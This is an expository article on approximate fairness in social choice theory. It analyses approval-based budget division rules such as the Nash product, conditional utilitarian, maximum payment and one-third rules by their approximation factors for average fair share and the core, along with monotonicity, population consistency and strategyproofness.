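# Approximate Fairness: Measuring How Far a Voting or Allocation Rule Falls Short of a Fairness Axiom

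## Fairness axioms and the factor alpha

Social choice theory studies rules that turn many people's preferences into one decision, such as who sits on a committee, which projects a city pays for, or how heirs split an estate. Researchers judge these rules by axioms, which are precise conditions that an outcome either meets or fails. A fairness axiom is a condition on who gets how much, for instance that no group of voters gets less than its numbers warrant. Approximate fairness measures how far a rule falls short of such an axiom. The measure, usually written alpha, is the smallest factor by which one must loosen the axiom for the rule to always meet it. A rule with a factor of 1 meets the axiom exactly, while a rule with a factor of 2 may leave a group with as little as half of what the axiom guarantees. Alpha is useful because most rules fail the demanding axioms, and some fail them far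 worse than others.

### A city and its sports clubs

In *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes*, Aziz, Lederer and colleagues (2024) start from a city council that wants to divide a fixed budget among the local sports clubs. Each voter submits an approval ballot, which lists the clubs they support without ranking them. The council can give any fraction of the budget to any club. An instance consists of the voters, the clubs and the ballots, and a rule gives a division of the budget for every possible instance. A voter's utility is the fraction of the budget that goes to clubs on their ballot, so a voter who approves rowing and chess has utility 0.35 if rowing gets 20% and chess gets 15%.

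This is a crude picture of what people want, but such preferences are easy to collect. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) concede in *Fair mixing* that it suits some cases, such as counting how many club meetings a person can attend, better than others, such as library funding, where projects may complement one another.

Fairness in this setting is based on the idea that each of the n voters owns 1/n of the budget. The simplest axiom, individual fair share, requires that every voter have utility at least 1/n, because each could have spent that much alone on an approved club. This guarantee does not grow with the number of voters who agree. If a thousand rowers submit identical ballots, the axiom still requires only 1/n for the rowing club, the same as for a single rower.

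The stronger axioms let voters pool their shares. A coalition is any group of voters who might jointly object to an outcome. Suppose the s members of a coalition all approve the same club. If they pool their shares, that club receives s/n of the budget and each member has utility s/n. Average fair share requires the average utility in every such coalition to be at least s/n, so some members may get less than s/n if others get enough more to make up for it.

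The core uses neither a common club nor averaging. A coalition of s voters may spend its s/n of the budget on any mix of clubs. An outcome is in the core if no coalition can do this in a way that makes at least one member better off and none worse off. Some papers count an objection only if every member gains. Neither axiom implies the other.

### Six voters and a factor of 3/2

Aziz, Lederer and colleagues illustrate these axioms with six voters and four clubs. Voters 1, 2 and 3 all approve club a, and each also approves one other club, b1, b2 and b3 respectively. Voters 4, 5 and 6 each approve only one club, again b1, b2 and b3 respectively. Suppose the council gives one third of the money to each b club and nothing to a.

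Every voter has utility 1/3, twice the individual fair share of 1/6. The council can also divide the spending among the voters so that each pays only for a club he or she supports: voters 1 and 4 pay their sixths to b1, voters 2 and 5 to b2, and voters 3 and 6 to b3. But voters 1, 2 and 3 are half the electorate and all support a. If they pooled their shares on a, each would have utility 1/2, which is larger than their current 1/3 by a factor of 3/2.

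An outcome satisfies average fair share up to alpha if, for every coalition of s voters with a common club, alpha times the coalition's average utility is at least s/n. The factor of the outcome is the smallest alpha that works, which equals the largest ratio, over all these coalitions, of what the members deserve to what they get on average. The remaining coalitions do not raise the factor here. The two supporters of b1 deserve 2/6 and get 1/3, any two supporters of a are in the same position, and a single voter deserves only 1/6. So the factor of this outcome is 3/2.

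The core gives the same factor by a different argument. A coalition of s voters controls s/6 of the money. Each club has at most three supporters, so the coalition can create at most 3 × s/6 = s/2 of utility among its members, an average of at most 1/2 each. No coalition can therefore raise all its members above 1/2, which is 3/2 of their current utility. The supporters of a can reach 1/2.

An exactly fair division exists in this instance. The Nash product rule picks the division that maximises the product of all voters' utilities, which here gives a quarter of the money to each of the four clubs. The supporters of a gain, with 1/2 each, while voters 4, 5 and 6 drop from 1/3 to 1/4 each. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that this rule meets both average fair share and the core on every instance.

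### Guarantees and bad instances

The factor of a rule is the worst factor of its outcomes over all instances. If a rule hands out thirds to the six voters, its factor for average fair share is at least 3/2, even if its outcomes have lower factors on every other instance.

An upper bound on the factor must hold for infinitely many instances, so only a proof can establish it, whereas a single bad instance is enough for a lower bound. For example, the uncoordinated equal shares rule splits each voter's 1/n of the budget evenly among all the clubs on that voter's ballot. Each voter has utility at least 1/n, because the voter's own share goes to approved clubs, and no coalition can deserve more than the whole budget, so the factor is at most n. This argument does not depend on the ballots, and it covers every rule that spends each voter's share only on clubs that voter approves.

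For the lower bound, Aziz and colleagues build an instance in which all n voters approve one popular club and each voter also approves n − 1 clubs that nobody else approves. Each voter gives the popular club 1/n², so it collects 1/n in total. A voter's utility is this 1/n plus the (n − 1)/n² the voter gives to their other clubs, or (2n − 1)/n². Since everyone approves the popular club, the electorate deserves a utility of 1. The factor is therefore at least n²/(2n − 1), which is more than n/2. With ten voters the utility is 0.19 and the factor is about 5.3, and with a thousand voters the factor is just over 500.

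The true factor lies between n/2 and n, so it grows linearly with the number of voters. When the lower and upper bounds are equal, the factor is tight and no proof can improve it. When they differ, the proof can be improved, a worse instance exists than any found so far, or both.

The worst case may be unrealistic, since few electorates consist of people who each like n − 1 clubs that no one else likes, and the factor doesn't measure how often a rule comes close to it. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, studied a related measure, the most a voter can gain by misreporting. For one of their rules, this gain grows with the number of voters in the worst case, but the average gain on simulated ballots was much lower than the theoretical bound.

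Some instances limit the factor that any rule can guarantee. Ezra and Garbuz (2026), in *Improved Impossibility Bounds for Maximin Share Allocations*, describe an instance with four people and eleven indivisible goods in which every allocation gives somebody at most 20/21 of their benchmark. To define the best possible factor, they find the allocation in each instance that gives the worst-treated person the largest fraction of their benchmark, then take the smallest of these fractions across all instances.

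The fraction 20/21 is below 1 because papers follow different conventions for alpha. Papers on budgets and committees usually multiply what the voters got by alpha, so alpha is at least 1 and smaller values are fairer. Papers on dividing goods multiply what a person deserves by alpha, so alpha is at most 1 and larger values are fairer. The six-voter outcome has a factor of 3/2 under the first convention and 2/3 under the second. For chores, which people want less of, alpha is at least 1 again.

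### Where the slack goes

A factor alpha can relax the core in two natural ways, and *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) sorts earlier work by which one it uses. With a utility factor, an objection counts only if the coalition's members gain by more than a factor of alpha. With a coalition-size factor, the required gain stays the same, but the coalition must be alpha times larger than its proposal would normally need. With divisible money and the utilities used above, the two give the same inequality, since halving a coalition's budget halves the utility it can buy.

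When seats are indivisible, a utility factor and a size factor are not equivalent. With 100 voters and a committee of 10, every 10 voters deserve one seat. Suppose 20 voters each have one approved member on the committee, and they propose two candidates whom all of them approve. Under the exact core, their objection is valid. A utility factor of 2 rules it out because each voter would go from one approved member to two, which is not more than double. A size factor of 2 also rules it out because a group would need 40 voters to claim two seats.

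Now suppose 15 voters share a favourite and have nobody on the committee. Their objection stands under the utility factor, because twice zero is still zero, but fails under the size factor, because a group now needs 20 voters to claim a seat. A purely multiplicative utility factor therefore never allows a rule to shut out a group that deserves a seat. A size factor does allow this for groups just above the threshold, but a large enough coalition keeps the full protection of the core and can object over a gain of a single seat.

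Multiplying an axiom's requirement by a positive factor alpha does not always make it satisfiable. Suppose two people both want one indivisible good. Proportionality requires that each person get at least half the total value, by their own valuation. Whoever goes without gets zero, which is less than any positive fraction of one half. Envy-freeness, under which nobody prefers another's bundle, fails in the same way, as Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang (2018) point out in *Fair Enough*. The same problem arises with shared goods. Fain, Munagala and Shah (2018), in *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods*, give the case of two people and two possible outcomes, each of which benefits only one of them.

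One remedy is additive slack, which lets a coalition object only if its members gain by more than a fixed amount. Fain and colleagues scale utilities so that each voter's favourite item is worth 1, and prove that with an additive slack of 2 an acceptable outcome always exists for committees, among other settings. But in a committee of ten, this slack means that no coalition smaller than a fifth of the electorate ever has a valid objection, even if it gets nothing. Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang make a similar complaint about an additive guarantee for goods that Lipton and colleagues published in 2004. Its slack is as large as the value of one item, so the guarantee is empty if one item is extremely valuable.

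The other remedy is to change the benchmark. A person's maximin share is the most they can secure by dividing the goods into one bundle per person and receiving the worst bundle. With one good and two people, the worst bundle is empty, so the share is zero and any allocation meets it. Because the benchmark is zero when someone must receive nothing, a multiplicative factor makes sense again.

The maximin share comes from economics. Budish (2008) proposed it in *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem*, a working paper on allocating course places to students, along with a weakened form of envy-freeness in which removing a single object from the other person's bundle must be enough to end the envy. Budish (2011) is the journal version. Budish relaxed the maximin share by requiring that each student get at least the share they would have in an economy with one additional student. Kurokawa, Procaccia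 and Wang instead asked what fraction of the original share everyone can have. For budgets, Fain, Goel and Munagala (2016) defined multiplicative and additive versions of the approximate core in *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem*.

### Lost fairness and lost welfare

Another family of worst-case ratios looks much the same on paper. It measures how much total utility a rule gives up, and it can point in the opposite direction from alpha. For the six voters:

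| Division of the budget | Utility of voters 1–3 | Utility of voters 4–6 | Factor for average fair share | Best possible total ÷ actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third to each b club | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| One quarter to each club | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Everything to a | 1 | 0 | no finite factor | 1 |

Giving everything to *a* produces the largest total utility, 3, but leaves half the voters with nothing. The exactly fair division produces a total that is a quarter lower.

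The best-known measure of this family is distortion, which Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced in 2006. According to the survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021), it measures the welfare lost because a rule has only limited information, typically rankings, and not the strength of people's preferences. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) defines it as the best possible total welfare divided by the welfare of the chosen outcome, in the worst case over all utilities consistent with the ballots. In an example from *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022), with the same ballots and the same outcome, a different choice could have raised total welfare by 23% under one set of utilities and by 91% under another. Distortion does not account for coalitions or entitlements, so a rule can have low distortion and still treat minorities badly.

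### Why accept an inexact guarantee

Sometimes no outcome satisfies an axiom exactly. Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang proved that with three or more people there are goods and valuations for which no allocation gives everyone their full maximin share. Such cases are rare. Several research groups had searched for one by computer and found none, and the counterexamples depend on very precise numbers. But a guarantee that covers every instance has to allow for them, so the guarantee is for a fraction of the share, set by the factor alpha.

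In other cases nobody knows whether an exactly fair outcome always exists, but researchers can prove a factor in the meantime. This was true of the core for committees with approval ballots from 2017, when researchers first posed the question, until September 2026, when Becker, Greger and Peters showed that a core outcome always exists. By contrast, Quanta Magazine's *With a Counterexample, Mathematicians Show That It's an Unfair World* (December 2026) reported that a widely studied benchmark of fairness and envy cannot always be achieved. For dividing chores, *EFX for Additive Chores* (2026) gives counterexamples to a strong form of near-envy-freeness for any group of four or more people and leaves the case of three open. A proved factor is still useful once such a question is settled, either as a fallback if exact fairness is impossible or as a yardstick for simpler rules if it is always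 possible.

The remaining reason applies even when an exactly fair rule is available, as it is for the sports clubs. The Nash product rule can return irrational shares, and Aziz, Lederer and colleagues note that even experts find it hard to check by hand that a proposed division is the right one. A club can also lose money because one more citizen approves it, or because two districts merge their elections. In one of their examples, a club gets 60% of the budget in one district and about 61% in another, but only about 56% when the two districts vote together. A council that has to explain the result to the club's members may well prefer a simpler rule, such as the maximum payment rule, and accept a factor of 2.

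## Dividing a budget: simple payment rules against average fair share

Aziz, Lederer and Vollen noted in May 2026 that the Nash product rule is the only commonly studied rule that meets average fair share. The other well-known rules have factors that grow in proportion to the number of voters. Aziz, Lederer and colleagues asked whether a rule simple enough to run by hand could do better, and proposed the maximum payment rule, which has a factor of 2 however many people vote.

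### The Nash product rule

Maximising the product of all voters' utilities is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms. The logarithm rises steeply near zero, so an extra percent of the budget adds more to the sum when it benefits voters with low utility. Every voter gets some utility, because a single zero would make the product zero.

Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin derived both fairness axioms from one inequality. Let u be a voter's utility under the Nash division and v the same voter's utility under some other division. If the council shifts a tiny part of the budget from the Nash division towards the other one, the sum of logarithms changes in proportion to the sum of (v − u)/u over all voters. The Nash division maximises the sum of logarithms, so this change cannot be positive, and the ratios v/u therefore add up to at most n.

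To prove average fair share, suppose the other division gives the whole budget to one club. Each supporter of that club then has v = 1, so for any s of them the values 1/u add up to at most n. Their harmonic mean utility (s divided by the sum of the 1/u) is therefore at least s/n, and so is their average utility, because the average is never below the harmonic mean. To prove the core, suppose s voters could use their s/n of the budget to make one of them better off and none worse off. Each of them would have a ratio v/u of at least n/s, and one would have more, so the s ratios would add up to more than n, which contradicts the inequality.

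The Nash division can also be split into individual payments. According to Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences*, each voter's 1/n goes to the clubs on their ballot in proportion to what those clubs receive overall. The division can therefore be computed by starting with equal shares for all clubs, letting every voter spend 1/n in proportion to the current shares, adding up the payments to get new shares, and repeating. The shares converge to the Nash division, quite quickly in practice. *Funding Public Projects* (2020) argues for the same rule when people put in their own money, partly because it gives them a reason to contribute.

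The rule is fair and a computer can run it, but its results are hard to justify. Suppose there are five voters and three clubs, with ballots {a}, {b}, {c}, {a, b} and {a, c}. The rule gives club a exactly 1/√5 of the budget, about 44.7%, and gives b and c about 27.6% each. A treasurer can round these numbers, but can explain a club's 27.6% share only by saying that this division maximises a product.

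The rule is also not monotone, meaning that a club can lose money when one more voter approves it. In the smallest example that Brandl and colleagues know of, with nine voters and four projects, an extra approval lowers a project's share from 66.6% to 65.8%. They have found no example with a large drop, so although the defect is awkward to defend, it may cost clubs little money.

### When districts merge

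A city could split the money among its districts and let each hold its own vote. If a city-wide vote gives a club less than any district would have given it, the club's supporters have a good reason to refuse to take part. This happens in the example of Aziz, Lederer and colleagues mentioned earlier, which has three clubs. In the first district three voters approve only a, three approve a and b, two approve b and c, and two approve only c. In the second, four voters approve a and c, two approve a and b, and each club has one voter who approves nothing else. The Nash product rule gives these shares:

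| Electorate | Club a | Club b | Club c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First district (10 voters) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Second district (9 voters) | 0.608 | 0.157 | 0.235 |
| Both together | 0.558 | 0.137 | 0.305 |

Both districts rank the clubs in the same order, with club a first, yet a still loses from the merger. In another example, with 400 voters, a club gets nothing when the districts vote separately but almost a third of the budget when they vote together.

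Conditions that forbid such surprises are called population consistency. The weak version requires only that when all districts reach the same result, the city reaches it too. The Nash product rule satisfies this, because a division that maximises the product in every district also maximises the citywide product. But real districts almost never get identical results, so the weak version rarely applies.

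The strong version requires every club's city-wide share to lie between its two district shares. No rule can satisfy this if it gives the whole budget to any club that appears on every ballot. Suppose four voters submit the ballots {a1, b1}, {a1, b2}, {a2, b1} and {a2, b2}. If one district contains the two supporters of a1 and the other contains the two supporters of a2, each district gives everything to its common club. Clubs b1 and b2 get nothing in either district, so they must get nothing in the city. If the boundary instead separates the supporters of b1 from those of b2, the same argument shows that a1 and a2 must get nothing, which leaves no club to receive the budget.

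Aziz, Lederer and colleagues settle on an intermediate version, ranked population consistency, which ranks the clubs in each district from the largest share to the smallest. From the top of the two rankings down to the first disagreement, each club's city-wide share must lie between its district shares. The Nash product rule fails this version, as club a shows.

### Three rules that spend each voter's share

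All the other rules in this section spend each voter's 1/n only on clubs the voter approves, which already limits the factor to n. They differ in how they choose among the clubs on a ballot.

Uncoordinated equal shares, the even split whose factor is more than n/2, satisfies the strong version of population consistency. It can do so only because it doesn't give the whole budget to a club that everybody approves.

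The conditional utilitarian rule, which Duddy introduced in 2015, gives each voter's share to the club on their ballot with the most supporters, splitting it evenly if there is a tie. This helps avoid wasting money on clubs with a single supporter. Brandl and colleagues give an equivalent description: the rule selects a division with the highest total utility among those that voters could produce by paying only for clubs they approve.

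However, favouring popular projects can leave a project with substantial support unfunded. Suppose ten people vote. Four approve the rowing club, and each of the four also approves a different neighbourhood club. Four others approve football and all four neighbourhood clubs. The last two approve only football. Football has six supporters, each neighbourhood club has five, and rowing has four. The rule gives football the shares of its six supporters. Each rowing supporter's tenth of the budget goes to a neighbourhood club, because that club has five supporters and rowing has only four, so rowing gets nothing.

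Every rower has a utility of 1/10. If they had pooled their money on rowing, each would have had 4/10, so the factor is 4 for both average fair share and the core. The neighbourhood clubs looked popular only because of voters who then spent their money on football. In the general version of this instance, n/2 − 1 voters share a club and each get a utility of 1/n, so the factor is at least n/2 − 1, or 499 with a thousand voters.

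The fair utilitarian rule, from a 2002 working paper by Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong, partly fixes this by giving each voter a weight, which starts at 1. The club with the largest total weight collects its supporters' shares. The weights of the voters who have not yet paid then rise together until another club reaches the same total. Its supporters pay if they still have money, and the process repeats. This works well for the ten voters. Football collects first, with a total of 6. The four rowers' weights then rise, and rowing reaches 6 when each weight is 1.5. The neighbourhood clubs would need a weight of 2, so rowing collects next.

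But voters who have already paid still count towards a club's total, so adding more of them can bring the problem back. Suppose there are twelve voters. Three approve the rowing club and a different neighbourhood club each, seven approve football and all three neighbourhood clubs, and two approve only football. Football collects first, with a total of 9. Each neighbourhood club then has 7 from voters who have already paid, and it reaches 9 once its one rower has weight 2. Rowing reaches 9 only once all three rowers have weight 3. The rowers' money therefore goes to the neighbourhood clubs again, and the factor is 3. In general, the factor is at least n/3 − 1 for n voters.

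The conditional and fair utilitarian rules are both monotone, but they fail even the weak version of population consistency. Aziz, Lederer and colleagues describe two districts, each with ten voters, where the conditional utilitarian rule gives 60% to a, 30% to b and 10% to c. When the districts merge, b drops to 25% and c rises to 15%. This happens because one voter approves both b and c, and that voter's share moves to c now that c has more supporters than b, even though four of c's seven supporters spend their money on a.

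### The maximum payment rule

The maximum payment rule fixes this by counting only voters who still have money. In each round, the club with the most such supporters collects their entire shares. A fixed order of the clubs breaks ties, and the rounds continue until all the money is gone. In the ten-voter example above, football collects six tenths of the budget. Rowing then has four supporters with money left and each neighbourhood club has one, so rowing collects the other four tenths.

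Aziz, Lederer and colleagues illustrate the rule with twelve voters. Four approve a and b, four approve only a, two approve b and c, one approves c and d, and one approves only d.

- Club a has eight supporters, more than any other club, and collects 8/12.
- Four voters still have money. Club c has three supporters among them, while b and d have two each, so c collects 3/12.
- The last voter approves only d, which collects 1/12.

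The outcome meets average fair share exactly, even though club b gets nothing and half the voters approve it. Four of b's six supporters have a utility of 8/12 from a, and the other two have 3/12 from c. Their average is 38/72, slightly more than the 1/2 that the six of them deserve, and no other group falls short either.

Speroni di Fenizio and Gewurz suggested the rule in 2019 as a way to turn approval ballots into votes for parties before handing out seats. Brill and colleagues later considered it for the same purpose and called it majoritarian portioning. Aziz, Lederer and colleagues then proved its properties as a way to divide a budget.

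The rule is monotone. Suppose one more voter approves club x. Until x collects, every other club has the same number of supporters with money left as before, and x has at least as many. So x collects no later than before. Since supporters can only run out of money as the rounds go by, x also collects from at least as many of them.

The rule also gives consistent results when districts merge. The amounts that clubs collect never increase from one round to the next, so the ranking by shares is also the order in which the clubs collect. If two districts agree on this ranking down to some club, that club collects at the same point in both districts and in the city, and the number of its supporters with money left in the city is the sum of the two district numbers. Its city-wide share is then the average of its district shares, weighted by the number of voters. In the two districts from the counterexample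 to the Nash product rule, club a gets 6/10 in the first and 7/9 in the second, so it gets 13/19, or about 68%, in the city.

### Why the factor is exactly 2

Take any group of s voters with a common club, and order them by the round in which they pay, with ties in any order. At the start of the round in which the first member pays, all s members still have money. The common club could therefore collect at least s/n in that round, so the club that collects the money gets at least that much. The first member approves that club and so has a utility of at least s/n. When the second member pays, at least s − 1 members had money at the start of the round, so the second member's utility is at least (s − 1)/n by the same argument. The guarantee falls by 1/n with each later member, down to 1/n for the last.

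The group's total utility is at least (s + (s − 1) + … + 1)/n = s(s + 1)/(2n), so its average utility is at least (s + 1)/(2n). This is more than half of the s/n that the group deserves, so the factor is at most 2.

Aziz, Lederer and colleagues show that 2 is tight with an instance in which the group gets little more than these guarantees. Ten voters all approve the rowing club, and each also approves a different small club. Each small club also has outside supporters who approve only that club. The first has ten of them, the second nine, and so on down to one for the last, so there are 65 voters in total.

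The first small club has eleven supporters, including one rower, and rowing has ten. The club receives its supporters' money, which leaves rowing with nine supporters who can still contribute. The second small club has ten, so it receives their money next. Rowing loses every round by one voter and receives nothing. The ten rowers have utilities of 11/65, 10/65 and so on down to 2/65, which average 1/10. The group deserves an average of 10/65, which is larger by a factor of 20/13, or about 1.54.

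With ℓ voters in the group, the same construction gives a factor of 2ℓ/(ℓ + 3), which approaches 2 as ℓ grows but never reaches it. A group of 100 gives 1.94. That instance has 5,150 voters, arranged so that one club loses a hundred times in a row by a single vote, which is unlikely to happen in an actual election.

### From one factor to the other

Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin show that an outcome can meet average fair share but fail the core, using four voters with ballots {a}, {a, b}, {b} and {c}. Giving 35% of the budget to a, 35% to b and 30% to c meets average fair share. But the first three voters own three quarters of the budget, and each would be about 7% better off if they split it evenly between a and b, so the core fails. The approximation factors for the two axioms can't differ arbitrarily, however, because Aziz, Lederer and colleagues prove that a bound on either one implies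 a bound on the other.

An outcome with a core factor of alpha has an average fair share factor of at most 2 × alpha. Suppose s voters have a common club. They could put their s/n on that club, and the core factor rules out a gain by a factor of more than alpha for all of them, so at least one member already has a utility of s/(alpha × n) or more. The remaining s − 1 voters still have a common club, so one of them has at least (s − 1)/(alpha × n), and so on. Adding up these bounds, as in the proof for the maximum payment rule, gives the group an average utility of more than s/(2 × alpha × n), while average fair share requires s/n.

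The other direction, from average fair share to the core, loses a larger factor. Suppose an outcome has a factor of alpha for average fair share, and compare it with any other division of the budget. As in the argument for the Nash product rule, take each voter's ratio of new utility to old, and average these ratios over all n voters. If a coalition of s voters could object with a gain of more than beta, each member's ratio would be at least beta × n/s, with at least one strictly higher, so the average would exceed beta. Any upper limit on this average is therefore also an upper limit on the core factor.

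The average is largest when the other division gives everything to a single club, because a mixture of clubs only averages their separate results. It then equals 1/n times the sum of 1/u over the club's supporters. If the club has s supporters, average fair share up to alpha guarantees that one of them has a utility of at least s/(alpha × n). Among the remaining supporters, one has at least (s − 1)/(alpha × n), and so on down to the last, who has at least 1/(alpha × n). The average is therefore at most alpha × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/s). The sum in parentheses is at most 1 + log n, with the natural logarithm, so the core factor is at most alpha × (1 + log n).

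The logarithm appears because average fair share constrains only averages. A few members of a large group may have very little as long as others make up for it, but the core depends on the ratios for those members.

For the maximum payment rule this gives a core factor of at most 2 × (1 + log n). A further instance shows that the factor does grow with n. It has twelve voters in three rows of four. The top row has one club that all four of its voters approve, the middle row has one club for each of two pairs, and each voter in the bottom row has a private club. There are also four shared clubs with four supporters each. Each voter in the top row approves two of these, and every other voter approves one.

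The top row's club ties with the shared clubs at four supporters. If ties always go against the shared clubs, the top row's club collects 4/12. The shared clubs then have two supporters each with money left, so they tie with the pairs' clubs, which collect 2/12 each. After that, all the remaining clubs tie at one supporter, so the private clubs collect 1/12 each and the shared clubs get nothing.

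| Voters | Utility under the maximum payment rule | Utility if each shared club gets a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Middle row | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Bottom row | 1/12 | 1/4 |

Every voter would gain by a factor of at least 3/2, so the whole electorate can object and the outcome is not Pareto efficient. With k rows of 2^(k−1) voters, everyone gains by a factor of at least k/2. Each additional row slightly more than doubles the electorate and adds only 1/2 to the factor, so the factor grows like the logarithm of n. With ten rows there are 5,120 voters, and the factor is at least 5 and at most about 19, far below the thousands that the older rules can reach.

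The maximum payment rule also shows that neither conversion can be improved much. Its factor is 2 for average fair share and logarithmic for the core, so any conversion from average fair share to the core must lose a logarithmic factor. In the instance with the rowers and their small clubs, the rule's core factor tends to 1 as the group grows while its factor for average fair share tends to 2, so any conversion from the core to average fair share must lose a factor of 2.

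### Paying in instalments

Under the maximum payment rule, each voter spends their whole share at once. Aziz, Lederer and colleagues also consider rules that let voters pay in instalments, which they call sequential payment rules. Such a rule fixes a schedule for each ballot length, with instalments that never increase and add up to the voter's whole share. In every round, the club offered the largest total collects it and drops out, and its supporters move on to their next instalment. The family includes the maximum payment rule, with the schedule 1, 0, 0 and so on, and uncoordinated equal shares, with equal instalments.

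Suppose that every voter in a large group approves two clubs, one shared by the whole group and one private. Each voter pays a fraction p of their share of the budget to the first of these clubs to collect and the remaining 1 − p to the second. If the group is the whole electorate and each private club has only one supporter, the shared club collects first and gets a fraction p of the budget. The group deserves the whole budget, so its members get about a fraction p of what they deserve, which is a reason to make the first instalment large.

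In the rowers' instance, by contrast, a larger p leaves the members with less. Outside supporters keep the total on offer to each private club just above the total on offer to the shared one. As the members pay their first instalments, the shared club's total falls from p times the group's size to 1 − p times that size. Each private club collects slightly more than the shared club's total at that point, so the private clubs give members, on average, about half of what the group deserves. The shared club then collects the second instalments, which adds 1 − p and brings the members' average to about 3/2 − p of what the group deserves.

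The smaller of these two fractions, p and 3/2 − p, is largest when p is 3/4, which gives a factor of 4/3. For longer ballots, the best schedule makes each instalment a third of the one before, for instance 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13 on a ballot with three clubs. If no ballot names more than t clubs, this one-third rule has a factor of exactly 3/2 × (1 − 3^(−t)), and no sequential payment rule has a lower one. The factor is 1 for single-club ballots, 4/3 for two clubs and 13/9 for three. It approaches 3/2 as ballots get longer, so without a limit on ballot length no rule in the family has a factor below 3/2.

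Discounts other than 1/3 give a worse factor. If each instalment is γ times the one before, the factor is 2/(1 + γ) for γ up to 1/3 and 1/(1 − γ) above that, so it is back to 2 at γ = 1/2.

On the twelve-voter ballots from before, the one-third rule gives 7/12 to a, 2.5/12 to b, 0.75/12 to c and 1.75/12 to d. Every club gets something, including b, which got nothing under the maximum payment rule. However, the one-third rule doesn't guarantee the whole budget to a club that is on every ballot. The maximum payment rule is the only sequential payment rule that does.

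A worse problem is that every rule in the family except the maximum payment rule and uncoordinated equal shares fails monotonicity. An instance with eleven voters shows how badly the one-third rule can fail it. Three voters approve only a, three approve a and c, four approve b and c, and one approves only b. Ties go to the club that comes first in the alphabet. In units of one voter's share, a and c are each offered 5.25 in total and b is offered 4, so a collects first. The voters who approve a and c now offer c only their second instalment, so c's total drops to 3.75 and b collects next with 4, which is 36% of the budget.

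Now one of the voters who approved only a adds b. That voter's first instalment shrinks from 1 to 3/4, so the total offered to a drops to 5 and c collects first. The four voters who approve b and c have therefore spent most of their money by the time b collects, and a also collects before b. Club b gets 2.25, or 20% of the budget. Gaining one supporter has reduced b's funding by more than two fifths, a far larger drop than the one known for the Nash product rule.

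The maximum payment rule avoids this because the size of a voter's payment doesn't depend on the length of the ballot. Uncoordinated equal shares avoids it because the order in which clubs collect makes no difference. A schedule of 2/3 and then 1/3 for all ballots with at least two clubs partially fixes the problem for rules that reach 3/2. It also has a factor of 3/2, and it is monotone as long as every voter must approve at least two clubs. But a council would then have to reject ballots from people who care about only one club.

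Otherwise, a council has to accept a factor of 2 instead of 3/2 if it wants a monotone rule from this family whose factor does not grow with the number of voters. Aziz, Lederer and colleagues consider this a small loss, which seems right because the instances where the factor comes close to 2 are so contrived. The table gives the factors and properties of each rule, and the last column shows the strongest version of population consistency that each rule meets.

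| Rule | Factor for average fair share | Factor for the core | Monotone | Population consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product | 1 | 1 | no | weak |
| Conditional utilitarian | between n/2 − 1 and n | between n/2 − 1 and n | yes | none |
| Fair utilitarian | between n/3 − 1 and n | between n/3 − 1 and n | yes | none |
| Uncoordinated equal shares | between n/2 and n | between n/2 and n | yes | strong |
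| Maximum payment | 2 | grows like log n | yes | ranked |
| One-third rule | 3/2 | at most 3/2 × (1 + log n) | no | ranked |

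## Dividing a budget: honesty and efficiency against fairness

Average fair share and the core are defined in terms of the ballots, so they protect people's real interests only if the ballots are sincere. The maximum payment rule gives some voters a reason to lie. Suppose four voters approve only club a, one approves a and c, two approve b and c, and the rule breaks ties alphabetically. Club a has five supporters and receives 5/7 of the budget. Clubs b and c then each have two supporters with money left, so b wins the tie and receives the other 2/7. The voter who approves a and c has a utility of 5/7.

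If that voter drops a and reports only c, club a still has four supporters and still collects first, with 4/7. But c now has three supporters with money left and b has two, so c collects 3/7. The voter likes both a and c, so their utility is now 1. The lie works because a is funded first with or without this voter, who can therefore use their seventh of the budget to help c beat b. The four voters who approve only a are worse off, since their utility drops from 5/7 to 4/7.

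A rule is strategyproof if no voter can gain by misreporting, whatever ballots the others submit. The maximum payment rule is monotone, so an extra approval never hurts the club that receives it, but monotonicity doesn't prevent voters from gaining by misreporting.

### Three properties that cannot go together

Strategyproofness is easy to achieve if fairness does not matter. The utilitarian rule gives the whole budget to the club with the most supporters. It is strategyproof and Pareto efficient (no other division is better for someone and worse for nobody). But if six of ten voters approve only club a and the other four approve only club b, those four get nothing.

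Positive share, a minimal fairness axiom, excludes this outcome by requiring every voter to have a utility above zero. Group fair share is stronger. It requires that, for every group of s voters, the clubs that at least one member approves together get at least s/n of the budget. Brandl and colleagues point out that a division meets this axiom exactly when one can split it into payments of 1/n per voter that go only to clubs the voter approves. The conditional utilitarian rule, the maximum payment rule and the Nash product rule all satisfy group fair share. It is much weaker than average fair share, because it counts money for any club that any member approves. In the earlier example with ten voters, the rowers' neighbourhood clubs together got four tenths of the budget, which is enough for group fair share even though each rower had a utility of only 1/10.

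The conditional utilitarian rule, which gives each voter's share to the most popular club on that voter's ballot, is also strategyproof. A sincere ballot adds one supporter to every club the voter likes and none to any other, and no other ballot would send more of the remaining voters' shares to the clubs this voter likes.

However, the rule is not efficient. If five voters cast the ballots {a}, {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d}, club a has three supporters and the others have two each, so a gets 60%, b gets 20%, and c and d get 10% each. Moving c's money to a and d's money to b would raise the first voter's utility from 60% to 70% and leave the other voters' utilities unchanged.

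In 2021 Brandl and colleagues proved that every strategyproof and efficient rule violates positive share once there are at least six voters and four clubs. If the rule treats all voters alike and all clubs alike, five voters are enough, and the proof is short. It starts with the ballots {a}, {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {a, b}. Swapping the names of b and c produces the same collection of ballots, so b and c must get equal shares. Positive share requires some money to go to b or c, because one voter likes only those two, so both shares are above zero. Since c gets some money, the fifth voter, who likes only a and b, has a utility below 1.

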